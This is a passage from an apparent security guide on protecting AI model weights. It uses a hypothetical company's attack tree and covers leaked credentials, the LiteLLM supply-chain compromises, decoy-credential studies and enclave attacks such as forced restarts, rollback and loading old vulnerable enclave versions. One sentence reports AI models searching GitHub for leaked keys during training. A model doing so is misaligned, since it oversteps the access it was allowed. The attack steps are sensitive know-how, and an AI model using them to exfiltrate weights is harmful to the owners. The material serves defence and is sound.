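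| B: forced restart, then key release | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| C: compromised build, then code in the enclave | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.032 |

Adding the last column gives 13.2%, which is slightly too high because it counts an operation twice if two of its routes work. The usual solution is to calculate the chance that every route fails. If the routes to the weights are independent, that is 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.92, or about 0.704, so the chance that at least one works is about 0.296. The attacker must then copy the weights out, so the chance of theft is 0.296 × 0.4, or about 11.8%.

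The calculation uses the 0.4 only once because all three paths end with the same file leaving under the same outbound limit. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) separates the steps in a similar way. Its attack model starts with an intruder who already has the unencrypted weights, and the remaining question is whether they can send out so much data slowly enough to avoid detection.

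Larkfield can now compare fixes. Halving the chance of copying out, from 0.4 to 0.2, brings the total down to 5.9%. Closing path A completely, while leaving everything else alone, brings it down to 6.9%. So although A is the most likely path, Larkfield would gain more from making the shared last step harder. (Halving the outbound allowance may not halve that chance, since much depends on how soon somebody notices the traffic.)

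### Are the numbers worth anything?

The team made these numbers up, but a real company would have little more to go on. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of weight theft, so there is no record for calculating how often leaked tokens or forced restarts lead to one. The figure of 11.8% is also more precise than anyone can justify.

RAND's scores offer a rough check on Larkfield's estimates. For an OC3 attacker, exposed credentials score 4, which means a 60–80% chance, while Larkfield's estimate for the leaked token is 30%. Outside code and infrastructure also score 4, but Larkfield puts the chance of a compromised build at 10%. The closest match for Path B is RAND's vector for known flaws without a full patch, which includes attacks that force a system to use an older version of a protocol. That vector scores 3, or 40–60%, compared with Larkfield's 20%.

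Larkfield may be right to go lower, because RAND's scores assume a company with basic security. But the team should be able to name the defences that account for each difference. If it can't explain why its build pipeline is so much safer than average, the 10% estimate is probably too low.

The team can also replace single estimates with ranges and see whether the best fix changes. Each row below changes one number and leaves the others as they were:

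| Estimates | No fix | Halve copying out | Close A (token) | Close B (restart) | Close C (build) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first estimated | 11.8% | 5.9% | 6.9% | 8.7% | 9.4% |
| Leaked token 0.1 | 8.5% | 4.3% | 6.9% | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| Leaked token 0.5 | 15.2% | 7.6% | 6.9% | 12.4% | 13.0% |
| Compromised build 0.6 | 24.1% | 12.0% | 21.3% | 22.3% | 9.4% |
| Copying out 0.8 | 23.7% | 11.8% | 13.8% | 17.4% | 18.8% |

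The estimate for copying the weights out has a large effect on the total but doesn't change the order of the fixes, because it multiplies everything equally, so Larkfield can choose a fix without agreeing on it. The other two estimates can change the order. Closing path A becomes the best fix if the chance of a leaked token is above about 0.42, and closing path C becomes the best if the chance of a compromised build is above about 0.38. RAND's score suggests that a build risk that high is quite possible, so the team should examine its build pipeline before it spends much on anything else.

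The assumption that the paths succeed independently is also weak. An attacker skilled enough for one path may be good at the others, and a carelessly written key policy would help with both A and B. If B and C worked only when A did, the total would be 6%. If no two paths worked in the same operation, it would be 13.2%. Halving the chance of success at the copying-out step lowers the total more than closing path A in both of these extreme cases, but not in every case between them.

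Attackers also adapt, which is a harder problem. If Larkfield closes path A, attackers may put more effort into forced restarts. Suppose that raises the probability of path B's first step from 0.2 to 0.4. The total would then be 10.6% instead of the predicted 6.9%, and most of the benefit would be gone. A shared step is harder to avoid, but attackers can adapt there too, for example by compressing the weights or carrying them out on a drive. Schneier advises recalculating the tree after a change, and that should include asking what an attacker would try next.

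The 11.8% total is much better for comparing fixes than for predicting theft. It covers only three paths and one operation. Five independent operations with the same odds would raise the chance of at least one theft to about 47%, and any path the team forgot would raise it further. A board that hears the figure without this explanation will probably mistake it for the company's overall risk of theft.

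### How the list changes with the asset

A list of attack paths is specific to what it protects. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeated RAND's exercise for algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. They consulted 20 experts and arrived at 44 vectors in the same nine categories. Six were new:

- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks insights;
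- risks from former employees;
- drawing information out of people in conversation (elicitation);
- surveillance from outside the premises;
- surveillance from inside;
- looking over someone's shoulder at a screen.

The new list has six more vectors than the old one, although password cracking and distillation no longer have their own entries and the categories for undermining and bypassing access control shrank from seven vectors to four. Access to data or networks grew from three vectors to nine, and human intelligence from five to seven. Most of these changes follow from a person's ability to remember and repeat an insight, but not a trillion weights.

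Larkfield's training recipe would therefore need a different attack tree. Transferring the serving copy at 4 MB/s takes almost three days, but a page describing the recipe would take well under a second, and an employee could simply explain it to someone. Securing the shared copying-out step, where Larkfield found its best fix for the weights, would offer almost no protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation instead, so that fewer people and devices hold the whole idea.

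Even a weak attacker has a good chance of stealing insights. The experts judged attacks through former employees, exposed credentials, misconfigurations, social engineering and the software supply chain feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Two years earlier, RAND had given amateurs the lowest score for supply chain attacks on weights. The scores may differ because the assets are different, because time has passed or because different experts gave them. Larkfield shouldn't copy scores from one list to the other without checking them.

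### When the list is good enough

No list of attacks is complete. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) repeats four questions from Shostack, the last of which is whether the team did a good enough job. Schneier suggests giving the attack tree to someone else to extend, and repeating this over several months if necessary. Larkfield can't leave its weights unprotected for that long, so it needs to decide when to start protecting them.

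Coverage is the easiest thing to check. Larkfield has chosen to defend against OC3, so each of the 29 vectors feasible for that class should appear in the tree or have a written reason for its absence. The same goes for each component and credential on the map. The list can also become too long. One of the tests that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied to a new vector was whether it needed different defences from the vectors already listed. Larkfield can apply the same test and merge entries that lead to the same fix.

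After that, the team should watch whether new paths change what it would do first. Suppose a reviewer suggests that an employee could take a bribe and carry an unencrypted checkpoint out on a drive, and the team puts the chance at 5%. The total rises from 11.8% to 16.3%. Halving the chance of copying out over the network would now leave 10.6%, and closing path A would leave 11.5%, so those two fixes stay in the same order. If checking the build pipeline hasn't changed that order either, Larkfield can start on the outbound limit while it works out how to stop the drive. Some fixes, such as deleting a forgotten checkpoint, take so little effort that they needn't wait for a ranking.

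## Leaked credentials: how they get out, what they open and how to limit them

Path A in Larkfield's attack tree starts with a leaked token. Such leaks are common because most credentials are short pieces of text that people and programs routinely copy. Most are also bearer credentials, which work for whoever presents them. A company may require a password and a code from a phone at login, but the token that the login produces usually works without either.

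### How credentials get out

Programmers often put a key in a configuration file while testing, then publish the file with the rest of their code. Truffle Security, which looks for such keys, found more than 9,000 key pairs for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, that were public and still active (Muncaster, 2026, *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys*). The owner of a leaked key has to revoke it so that the service stops accepting it, because deleting the file leaves the key in the code repository's history and in any copies other people have made. AI models may look for leaked keys too. OpenAI reported that its models had searched the code-hosting site GitHub for them during training (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*).

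Programs record the requests they receive, and a request normally carries the caller's credential, so credentials end up in logs. In March 2026, LiteLLM (2026) reported a logging bug in its open-source gateway, which gives a company one connection to many AI providers. If a customer's own safety filter returned a whole request, the gateway could log all of it, including API keys in plain text. The keys could then reach the monitoring system, where anyone with access could read them. Companies tend to let many more people read logs than log in to the machines that produce them.

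Many companies use environment variables to give credentials to the programs on their serving hosts. Any code in such a program can read them, and so can an outsider if the host accidentally publishes the file that lists them. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an experiment in which two researchers put decoy AWS credentials in such files on honeypots. In six days, one operator took 53 of them. The first 17 went to a machine in Tokyo, and within ten seconds somebody was trying to run an AI model with them, which was too fast for a person watching for alerts to react.

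A poisoned package is outside software to which an attacker has added malicious code. On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two poisoned versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. The versions stayed there for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner in LiteLLM's build pipeline that attackers had compromised earlier. The malicious code collected environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and keys for logging in to remote machines. It could also reach companies that had never chosen LiteLLM, because other packages install LiteLLM automatically. In its reconstruction of the attack, the security firm SOCRadar put the number of exposed organisations at more than 2,500. Builds set to install one exact earlier version, a practice called pinning, were safe.

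Contractors and suppliers often hold credentials for their customers' systems, so a breach at one supplier can lead to breaches at many customers. Attackers stole credentials belonging to the supplier Qubole and used them to enter its customers' AWS accounts, search for more secrets and download storage buckets (large online folders), according to Capstone Technologies Group's *TruffleHog-Linked Hackers Exploit Trusted AWS Access to Breach Cloud Environments*. An AI company might well keep model checkpoints in such a bucket.

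Credentials also get out through AI services. A developer who asks a chatbot why a script fails may paste in the whole script, including its keys, and a coding agent may send a configuration file without the developer noticing. The text can then pass through several companies before it reaches a model.

### The Dragos experiment

The industrial security company Dragos tested what happens to secrets in prompts (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). From July to November 2026, it sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and decoy credentials, including working AWS keys to empty accounts that logged every attempt to use them. When somebody used a decoy, Dragos could tell which prompt, model and privacy setting it came from.

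Attackers were stealing data from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and so obtained a couple of hundred AWS keys. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026), some of those keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived, though nobody has confirmed this.

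*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the decoy credentials appeared in tens of thousands of requests to AWS. Attackers tested some of the keys within hours. They then looked through storage, searched for more credentials, and tried to switch on AI models and create new users.

Privacy settings did not prevent the thefts. Some of the stolen requests carried a Zero Data Retention flag, which tells the provider not to store the prompt but does not stop an intruder from copying the request as it arrives.

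Other leaks happened without a break-in. Some resellers of cheap model access logged their customers' prompts, and at least one tried passwords found in them. Dragos also found that a Chinese AI laboratory had opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or no retention. Someone posted one of these links in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent it, so a stored copy must have existed.

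OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to outside providers, responded by removing three providers and withdrawing the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints (a provider's entry points for particular models), according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). OpenRouter had not named the three by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), and they may not be the three that Dragos found.

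There were at least three breaches, and there may have been more, because a decoy reveals a theft only if the thief tries to use it. But Dragos found stolen prompts, not stolen weights. The lesson for Larkfield mainly concerns its own staff. If an engineer pastes a credential into an outside AI service, that credential has leaked, whatever the privacy setting, and Larkfield should revoke it.

### LiteLLM's unrevoked master key

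In October 2026 an attacker compromised LiteLLM a second time. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traced the attack to a single key:

1. On 27 May somebody at LiteLLM published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. The company soon noticed, removed the file and made a note to revoke the keys in it, but never revoked the master key.
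2. On 10 October the attacker used that key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token there. The agents needed a token to propose changes to code. This one belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's entire GitHub organisation, and nobody had restricted what it could do.
3. The attacker used the owner's token to run jobs in LiteLLM's internal repositories. The jobs sent out the credentials available to them, including the tokens of two engineers.
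4. On 21 October the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the protections on the release system and redirect it to a lookalike repository. One stolen token started a release, and another approved it.
5. LiteLLM's own pipeline then built, signed and published the malicious version.

The key had been public for 136 days before the attacker used it. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) dates the jobs that targeted the engineers' tokens to a two-minute window. The attacker then deleted the job records.

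PyPI blocked the malicious version of LiteLLM after an hour and 44 minutes. By then it had been downloaded about 49,000 times, according to a count by the security company Wiz cited in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing AWS credentials that the malware had stolen. No organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach by 26 October.

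LiteLLM rebuilt its release pipeline after March, when the attackers appeared to have bypassed the old one and uploaded their packages directly. In October, the attacker used the owner's stolen token to switch off the new pipeline's protections, then took over the pipeline. One principle of the new pipeline was to keep fewer secrets in environment variables (LiteLLM, 2026), but jobs in LiteLLM's repositories could still read enough secrets to give the attacker two more identities.

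### Using a model and copying its weights

The thieves in most of these cases wanted to run AI models at someone else's expense, and they have automated much of the work. *Beyond valid credentials* (McCloskey, 2026) describes tools that take a list of stolen AWS keys, identify each key's owner and test which AI models the key can be used to run. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reports underground markets for such credentials.

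A thief may do much less with a credential than it allows. *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an attack that began with a leaked AWS administrator key and was investigated by FortiGuard Labs, the security company Fortinet's research arm. The attackers used the key to subscribe to paid AI models and run up charges. Someone with an administrator key can normally also read stored files, create users and change other people's permissions. If a similar key leaked from Larkfield and the only visible damage was a large bill, the company would still have to check whether anyone had accessed the weights.

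Other credentials only let someone use a model. In the unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026, for example, the people who got in could use the model but did not obtain its weights.

Access to ordinary business systems is harder to classify. In October 2026, researchers at the company Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. They got in through third-party software, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Anthropic said the researchers had seen some sales, personnel and IT data but no source code or model weights, according to *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026). Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company closed the access that day. But the data included messages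 from Slack, a workplace chat service, and staff sometimes send each other passwords and tokens in chat. A company in this position has to work out what an intruder could have done next with anything in those messages.

### Tracing a credential's reach

A credential's reach is everything someone holding it could eventually get to, both within and beyond its official permissions. The reach of LiteLLM's leaked master key included every release of the company's software, though the key's owner would probably have described it as the key to an experimental agent platform.

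Larkfield can find a credential's reach as follows:

1. List everything the credential directly permits its holder to read, change, run or issue.
2. For each item on the list, ask what it gives access to in turn. A file or log may contain other credentials. The right to run code gives access to whatever that code can reach, and the right to change a rule gives access to whatever the rule protects.
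3. Add anything new to the list, then repeat the second step for the new items.
4. Stop when a complete round adds nothing.

The procedure always ends, because a company has a finite number of systems and credentials. Suppose Larkfield applies it to the token one of its engineers uses for the code repository. The staff handbook describes this token as granting permission to read code and run tests.

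| Round | New on the list | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Source code; the right to run test jobs | The token permits both directly |
| 2 | A deployment token; a monitoring token | Test jobs receive them as environment variables |
| 3 | The right to start jobs on the training cluster; the logs of every system | The deployment token controls the scheduler, and the monitoring token opens the logs |
| 4 | Decrypted checkpoints; an administrator's token | Jobs on the cluster can load checkpoints, and the administration console once logged a whole request |
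| 5 | The KMS policy; the software on every serving host | The administrator may change both |
| 6 | The decrypted serving copy | The KMS will release the key to any code that the edited policy approves |
| 7 | Nothing | |

The engineer's token therefore gives access to the weights by two routes, through the training cluster and through the console. Taking the deployment token away from the test jobs would close only the first route, and deleting the administrator's token from the logs would close only the second. Larkfield can close both by running test jobs without any stored credentials, since both routes depend on the stored credentials in round 2. It should still revoke the administrator's token and stop the console from logging whole requests, because many other people can read those logs.

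When a step needs a second person's approval, whoever writes the list should record that approval as an obstacle, then check whether anything else on the list would let an attacker get past it. In LiteLLM's case, the attacker had one token that could switch off the approval rule and two more that could satisfy it.

Tracing every credential by hand would take a long time, so Larkfield could work backwards from the weights. It would list the people and programs that can decrypt the weights or edit the KMS policy, then everyone who can act as one of those people or change one of those programs, and so on. This finds all the credentials that reach the weights, and the team can leave the rest until later. Tracing in either direction will miss routes that depend on an unknown software flaw, because such a flaw gives an attacker access that the permissions don't show.

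In Larkfield's attack tree, the team put the chance of a leaked token at 0.3 and the chance that the attacker could then edit the key policy at 0.5. Halving either number lowers the overall chance of theft from 11.8% to about 9.4%. Preventing leaks reduces the first number, and restricting the token's permissions reduces the second. The second reduction is easier to verify because Larkfield can look up who may edit the policy but can't know how many tokens have leaked.

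### How much a short lifetime helps

A token can be set to expire. This most clearly helps against a thief who has to keep using the token throughout a copy. Sending out Larkfield's 1 TB serving copy at 4 MB/s takes about 69 hours, so if tokens lasted an hour, the thief would have to renew the token about 70 times.

| Time the credential works | Most that can leave at 4 MB/s | Share of the serving copy |
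|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3.6 GB | 0.4% |
| 1 hour | 14.4 GB | 1.4% |
| 12 hours | 173 GB | 17% |
| 7 days | 2.4 TB | All of it, more than twice |
| 136 days, as with LiteLLM's master key | 47 TB | All of it, 47 times |

Each renewal gives Larkfield a chance to refuse and leaves a log entry that somebody might notice. A short lifetime also makes old leaks harmless. If LiteLLM's master key had expired after an hour, it would have been useless in October.

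But the calculation fails if the attacker uses the first hour to get lasting access. The attackers in the Dragos experiment tried to create new users and new API keys, neither of which would necessarily expire with the stolen credential. Path A needs the token only for the seconds it takes to edit the KMS policy, after which the attacker's own code can request the decryption key. An attacker might also use the token to start a job that copies the weights and keeps running after the token expires, or could stay on the machine the token came from and collect each new one as it arrives.

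Larkfield therefore has to limit what a short-lived token can create or change. Ordinary tokens shouldn't be able to add users, issue keys or edit policies. Staff who need to do these things could prove their identity again each time. GitHub has a check like this for sensitive actions, but the kind of token that LiteLLM's attacker stole was exempt. Larkfield should therefore test whether its own tokens can bypass the check. It should also send an alert whenever somebody creates a user or key, and store the alert where that person can't delete it.

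Very short token lifetimes make an outage of the identity provider more disruptive. If Larkfield's tokens last an hour and its identity provider is down for two, every program that depends on those tokens will stop. Fifteen-minute tokens would leave even less time for repairs and do little more to stop thieves who need only seconds. An hour seems reasonable for staff and build jobs, as long as the rules on creating lasting access are strict.

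### Comparing the fixes

The best fix depends on how the thief got the credential and how fast they act. The table compares three situations: a thief finds an old leak, a thief uses a fresh leak within minutes, and an intruder is still on the machine that uses the credential.

| Fix | Old leak | Fresh leak | Intruder on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime | Stops it | Limits it, unless the thief gains lasting access | Little help, because the intruder gets the new token too |
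| Credential bound to hardware | Stops it | Stops it | Little help, because the intruder can use the hardware |
| Workload identity | Usually leaves nothing to find | Limits it, if the credentials are short-lived | Little help, because the intruder can ask for credentials |
| Least privilege | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Secret scanning | Stops it if somebody revokes the key | Often too late | No help |
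| Decoy credentials | Raise an alarm if the thief uses one | Raise an alarm if the thief uses one | Raise an alarm if the intruder uses one |
| Tested revocation | Stops it once somebody knows | Stops later use | Works only after staff remove the intruder |

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access it needs. It is the only fix here that reduces the damage in all three situations without anyone having to notice the theft. LiteLLM's agents needed to propose code changes, and a token limited to that would probably have ended the attack at the second step. However, least privilege can't remove access that a program needs. Larkfield's training cluster has to load checkpoints, so an intruder there can load them too.

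A credential bound to hardware depends on a secret that never leaves a chip, such as the one in a security key. The chip answers a new challenge each time, so a copy of an old answer is useless. Companies often protect only the login this way and then issue an ordinary token that anyone can copy, so the binding has to cover the token as well. It also has to stay in force when staff are under time pressure. LiteLLM's releases normally needed approval from an account that worked only on one device in its office, but the company had relaxed this rule a few days before the attack to publish fixes faster. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token. Larkfield should therefore ensure that the credentials such a rule is meant to check can't be used to change it.

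With a workload identity, a program doesn't store a key. The platform that runs the program confirms its identity and gives it temporary credentials. After the October attack, LiteLLM began signing its releases in a way that doesn't need a stored signing key. Removing a stored key means it can't leak, but malicious code inside the program can still request credentials from the platform, just as the program does. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on cloud machines, the October malware also requested the credentials of the machine's own role.

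Larkfield's enclaves are better protected, because the KMS checks their code before releasing the key. Malware that changed the code on a running host would fail that check after a restart, but a poisoned package that entered through the build pipeline would pass, because Larkfield would have approved the build that contained it. Pinning versions and waiting a few days before installing a new one would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, though waiting also delays urgent security fixes.

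Secret scanners search code, logs and files for text that looks like a credential. They work best before publication, when they can block the change and nobody outside has seen the key. They miss passwords without a recognisable format. Attackers also use scanners, and those in the Qubole case used a popular one, TruffleHog, to check the secrets they had found. Finding a leaked key doesn't disable it. LiteLLM spotted its leaked master key quickly, but the key stayed valid.

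A decoy credential has no legitimate use, so any attempt to use it is a strong sign of theft. Larkfield could put a different decoy in each place where credentials might leak, such as the environment variables of its serving hosts, the build pipeline, the logs and the engineers' laptops. An alert would then show which place the thief had read. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes a free tool from Tracebit that adds decoy AWS credentials to jobs on GitHub. Decoys cost little, but a careful attacker may recognise one or take only the credential they came for, so the lack of an alert doesn't prove that nobody has been there.

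Larkfield should start with the test jobs, because removing their credentials takes little effort and closes both routes in the example. Next it should place decoys, which it can do in a day or two, while it works on replacing stored keys with workload identities, which is slower. Hardware-bound credentials matter most for the few people who can edit the KMS policy, so it could issue them to those people first and to other staff later.

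### Practising revocation

Revocation often fails because nobody is sure what will break. A company that has used the same key for three years may not know which programs depend on it, so staff put off revoking it until they have time to find out. Practice solves this problem before there is an emergency. Larkfield could choose one credential a month and do the following:

1. List the programs and people that use it, then give them a replacement.
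2. Revoke the old credential and start a timer.
3. Try the old credential from another machine, along with any tokens or sessions it created.
4. Stop the timer when none of them work, and note anything that broke unexpectedly.

The third step matters because revoking a credential may not end the sessions it has already opened. Some services also check only a token's signature and expiry date, not whether it has been revoked. A revoked token still works on these services until it expires, which is another reason to keep lifetimes short.

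The exercise should sometimes take place at night. In October, LiteLLM's staff noticed the malicious release shortly before 6 am local time, and PyPI had frozen it by 6:23. The malicious Docker images, packaged copies of the software kept in a different store, stayed up for almost another hour because the company had to wake the people with access to that store.

After a real theft, Larkfield would have to work in a different order, first revoking the stolen credential and accepting the outage, then removing the attacker from any machine they control before putting new credentials there. Otherwise the attacker would steal the replacements too. Larkfield would also have to revoke every other credential the stolen one could reach, which is much faster if it already has a list of them. LiteLLM couldn't be sure which tokens the attacker had taken, so it removed all but one member from its GitHub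 organisation and began revoking all its tokens.

Finally, somebody has to look for what the attacker left behind by checking every user, key and policy change since the credential first leaked, even if the company discovered the leak much later. For LiteLLM's master key, the search would have to start on 27 May. Larkfield can do this only if it keeps its logs for long enough. If its logs went back 90 days, it could not rule out a change made in the first six weeks after such a leak.

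## Forced restarts of serving systems

Path B in Larkfield's attack tree begins with a forced restart. An enclave protects a program only while the program is running. Once the power is off, an attacker can replace the program's saved data with an older version undetected, as Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman explain in *TEE Is Not a Healer* (2025). Starting up again brings other risks. The host has to choose its software, the KMS has to release a key, counters may go back to zero, and a crash may write memory contents to a disk. Most companies would treat a forced restart as just an outage, which it usually is.

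There appears to be no published study of forced restarts as a class of attack on model weights. Papers on enclaves often exclude denial of service, as does *FlexServe* (2026), a design for running language models securely on phones. *Memoir*, by Parno, Lorch and colleagues, gives the usual reason, that an attacker who controls the power could always switch the computer off. This justifies ignoring the outage, but not ignoring what happens when the machine restarts. Much of the evidence in this section comes from other kinds of system, and some of the attacks are inferences.

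### What happens when a host starts

Suppose Larkfield's hosts follow the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe. They start like this:

1. The host starts its operating system and the loader program.
2. The loader picks a copy of the enclave software and starts it.
3. The loader fetches the encrypted weights from storage and passes them into the enclave.
4. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays in the enclave, can decrypt it.
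5. The hardware signs an attestation that covers the temporary public key as well as the enclave's code.
6. The loader relays the attestation to the KMS, together with an encrypted copy of the data key, which is the key that unlocks the weights.
7. The KMS checks the attestation against its policy. If it passes, the KMS decrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves the KMS, encrypts it again with the enclave's temporary public key and sends it back.
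8. The enclave decrypts the data key, uses it to decrypt the weights, and begins answering requests.

Envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts another, means that the KMS handles only a few bytes instead of a terabyte. The temporary keys also protect against an attacker who controls the loader and records everything it relays. The attacker can't decrypt the recorded reply after a restart, because the private key needed to do so disappeared with the old enclave.

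But an attacker who controls the host can still decide which enclave software starts in step 2, which encrypted file the loader fetches in step 3, and when these steps happen.

### How attackers cause restarts

An attacker with access to Larkfield's scheduler or administration console can restart any host, and one inside the data centre can cut the power. An ordinary customer may also be able to force a restart. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, built a tool that sends a model server many overlapping requests and varies their timing. They ran it on vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving models, for eight hours each. It found 15 possible vulnerabilities, and the developers have confirmed 10.

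In one case, a mixture of valid requests crashed SGLang. The server accepted each kind of request on its own, but the combination caused errors in its record of which adapters were loaded. The crash happened some time after the requests that caused it, and the logs showed normal responses until then. The tests used a very small model, though the faults were in the serving software.

A crash like this doesn't always restart the enclave. If one worker process fails while another keeps the weights in memory, the KMS doesn't have to release the key again. If the failed process held the weights, the host may have to repeat the whole start sequence. Larkfield can find out which happens by crashing a test host.

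Forced restarts may not stand out, because programs on cloud services restart often, as *CRISP* (2024) notes. A patient attacker may not need to force one, since the next software update will restart every host.

The table lists seven things an attacker might gain and how well other research supports each one.

| Possible gain | Support from other systems | Inferred for weight servers |
|---|---|---|
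| A host running old, flawed enclave software | Described for enclaves, and named as a risk for model weights | That a company's KMS would still accept the old version |
| Old saved data | Analysed in detail, with several working defences | Which saved data would help to steal weights |
| An offline KMS brought online | None found | The whole attack |
| A KMS that has lost its keys | Enclaves are known to lose their memory when they restart | That an attacker would then target the recovery |
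| Clues from repeated crashes | Demonstrated against web and database servers | That it works on serving software inside an enclave |
| A file containing the contents of memory | A known danger of debugging tools, including those on accelerators | That a file from a working enclave would contain weights or keys |
| A fresh outbound allowance | Analysed for counters that limit wrong PINs | That outbound limits have the same weakness |

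### Restarting into an old enclave

Suppose somebody finds a flaw in version 12 of Larkfield's enclave software, and the company releases version 13. The KMS has to accept both versions while the 50 hosts change over. The operations team also asks to keep version 12 on the approved list for a few weeks, in case version 13 has problems.

An attacker who controls one host's loader can now force a restart and load version 12. The hardware produces a genuine attestation for it, and the KMS releases the key because version 12 is still on the list. The attacker then uses the known flaw to run code next to the decrypted weights. Getting a copy of version 12 is probably easy, since enclave software normally contains no secrets and companies don't encrypt it.

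Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes a similar attack on small connected devices, in which an attacker reinstalls outdated enclave software to regain access to the data it protected.

An attacker with a spare machine of the right kind could start version 12 there without forcing a restart, unless the KMS policy also limits which machines may request the key. Forcing a restart is more useful to an attacker who controls only a host already running version 13.

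The fix is to withdraw version 12's permission. Larkfield could give every version an expiry date when it joins the list, so that nobody has to remember to remove it. It could also remove any version with a known security flaw at once. In the attack tree, the team put the chance that the KMS would release the key to old software at 0.5. Reducing that to 0.05 would lower the overall chance of theft from 11.8% to about 9.0%, nearly as low as the 8.7% that would remain if path B were closed completely.

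Withdrawing permission stops only future key releases. Hosts still running version 12 already have the decrypted weights in memory, so Larkfield also has to restart them. If an attacker may already have taken the data key, Larkfield should also re-encrypt the weights with a new one, although this won't protect any encrypted copy the attacker has already stolen.

A rule that software may only move to newer versions would stop Larkfield from returning to version 12, which it may badly need if version 13 keeps crashing. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier defences wrongly treated every return to an old version as an attack. The system it describes allows a return if a policy authorises it, and records the return in a log that shows any tampering. Larkfield could let two people approve an old version for 24 hours, provided it has no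 known security flaw. If it has one, as version 12 does, it is safer to fix the flaw in the old code and release the result as version 14.

### Restoring old saved data

The list of approved versions is itself saved data, so it is open to a rollback attack. If an attacker restores last week's copy and restarts the KMS, version 12 is approved again. Encrypting and signing the list doesn't prevent this, because last week's copy was also validly encrypted and signed.

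*Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, gives an example from the messaging service Signal. Signal's users can back up a secret and protect it with a short PIN, and an enclave counts wrong guesses so that nobody can try every PIN. A malicious cloud provider could make a few guesses, crash the program, restore the old count and guess again.

The simplest defence against rollback is a hardware counter that can only go up. Each time the program saves its data, it raises the counter and writes the new number into the saved copy. When it restarts, it accepts only a copy whose number matches the counter. But if the machine crashes after raising the counter and before saving the data, every copy on the disk is out of date and the program will never start again. Parno and colleagues use this example to show that a rollback defence can cause a permanent outage.

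The Memoir system keeps a short summary of all the requests the program has received in a small protected memory. The host saves each request before the program acts on it, so after a crash it can supply the last saved data and the same request again. Memoir rejects any different request. The program always gives the same answer to the same input, so an attacker who forces a crash learns nothing new. The protected memory is the weak part because it wears out after about 100,000 writes, which is less than 28 hours at one write per second. A second version of Memoir writes to it only twice each time the machine starts, but needs a backup power supply because it can't survive a sudden power cut.

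Angel and colleagues report that hardware counters are slow and can wear out in days, and that removing a battery or reinstalling software often resets them. Each counter also belongs to one machine, which is a problem if a program gets its key from a KMS and can therefore run on any machine. *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (2018) describes an attack that starts the program on a second machine, where the counter happens to match an old copy of the data.

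Later designs use a group of machines instead. In *ROTE* (2017), machines keep counters for each other, and an attacker has to reset all of them to break the protection. Nimble requires agreement from a majority. Suppose Larkfield used it with three small enclaves, each remembering the latest version of the KMS's list:

1. When the list changes, at least two of the three must record the change.
2. When the KMS restarts, it sends them a random number and asks which version is the latest.
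3. At least two must sign the same answer together with that random number, so an attacker can't reuse an old reply.

At most one of the three can have missed the change, so last week's list can never get two signatures. The small enclaves can't restart with old data either, because they can't restart at all. If one fails, the group replaces it with a new one. Angel and colleagues measured delays of about 3 to 30 milliseconds, which Larkfield wouldn't notice during a start that loads a terabyte.

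Larkfield doesn't need this on all 50 hosts. The serving enclaves load fixed weights and don't have to save anything, so the simplest protection is to keep it that way. The KMS does need it, as does anything that keeps a count across restarts, such as the system that enforces the outbound limit.

An attacker who controls the loader could also give the enclave an older model encrypted with the same key, perhaps one with weaker safety training. No weights would leak, but customers would get the wrong model. Larkfield can prevent this by using a new key for each model, or by having the enclave compare the file's fingerprint with the expected one.

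### Bringing an offline KMS online

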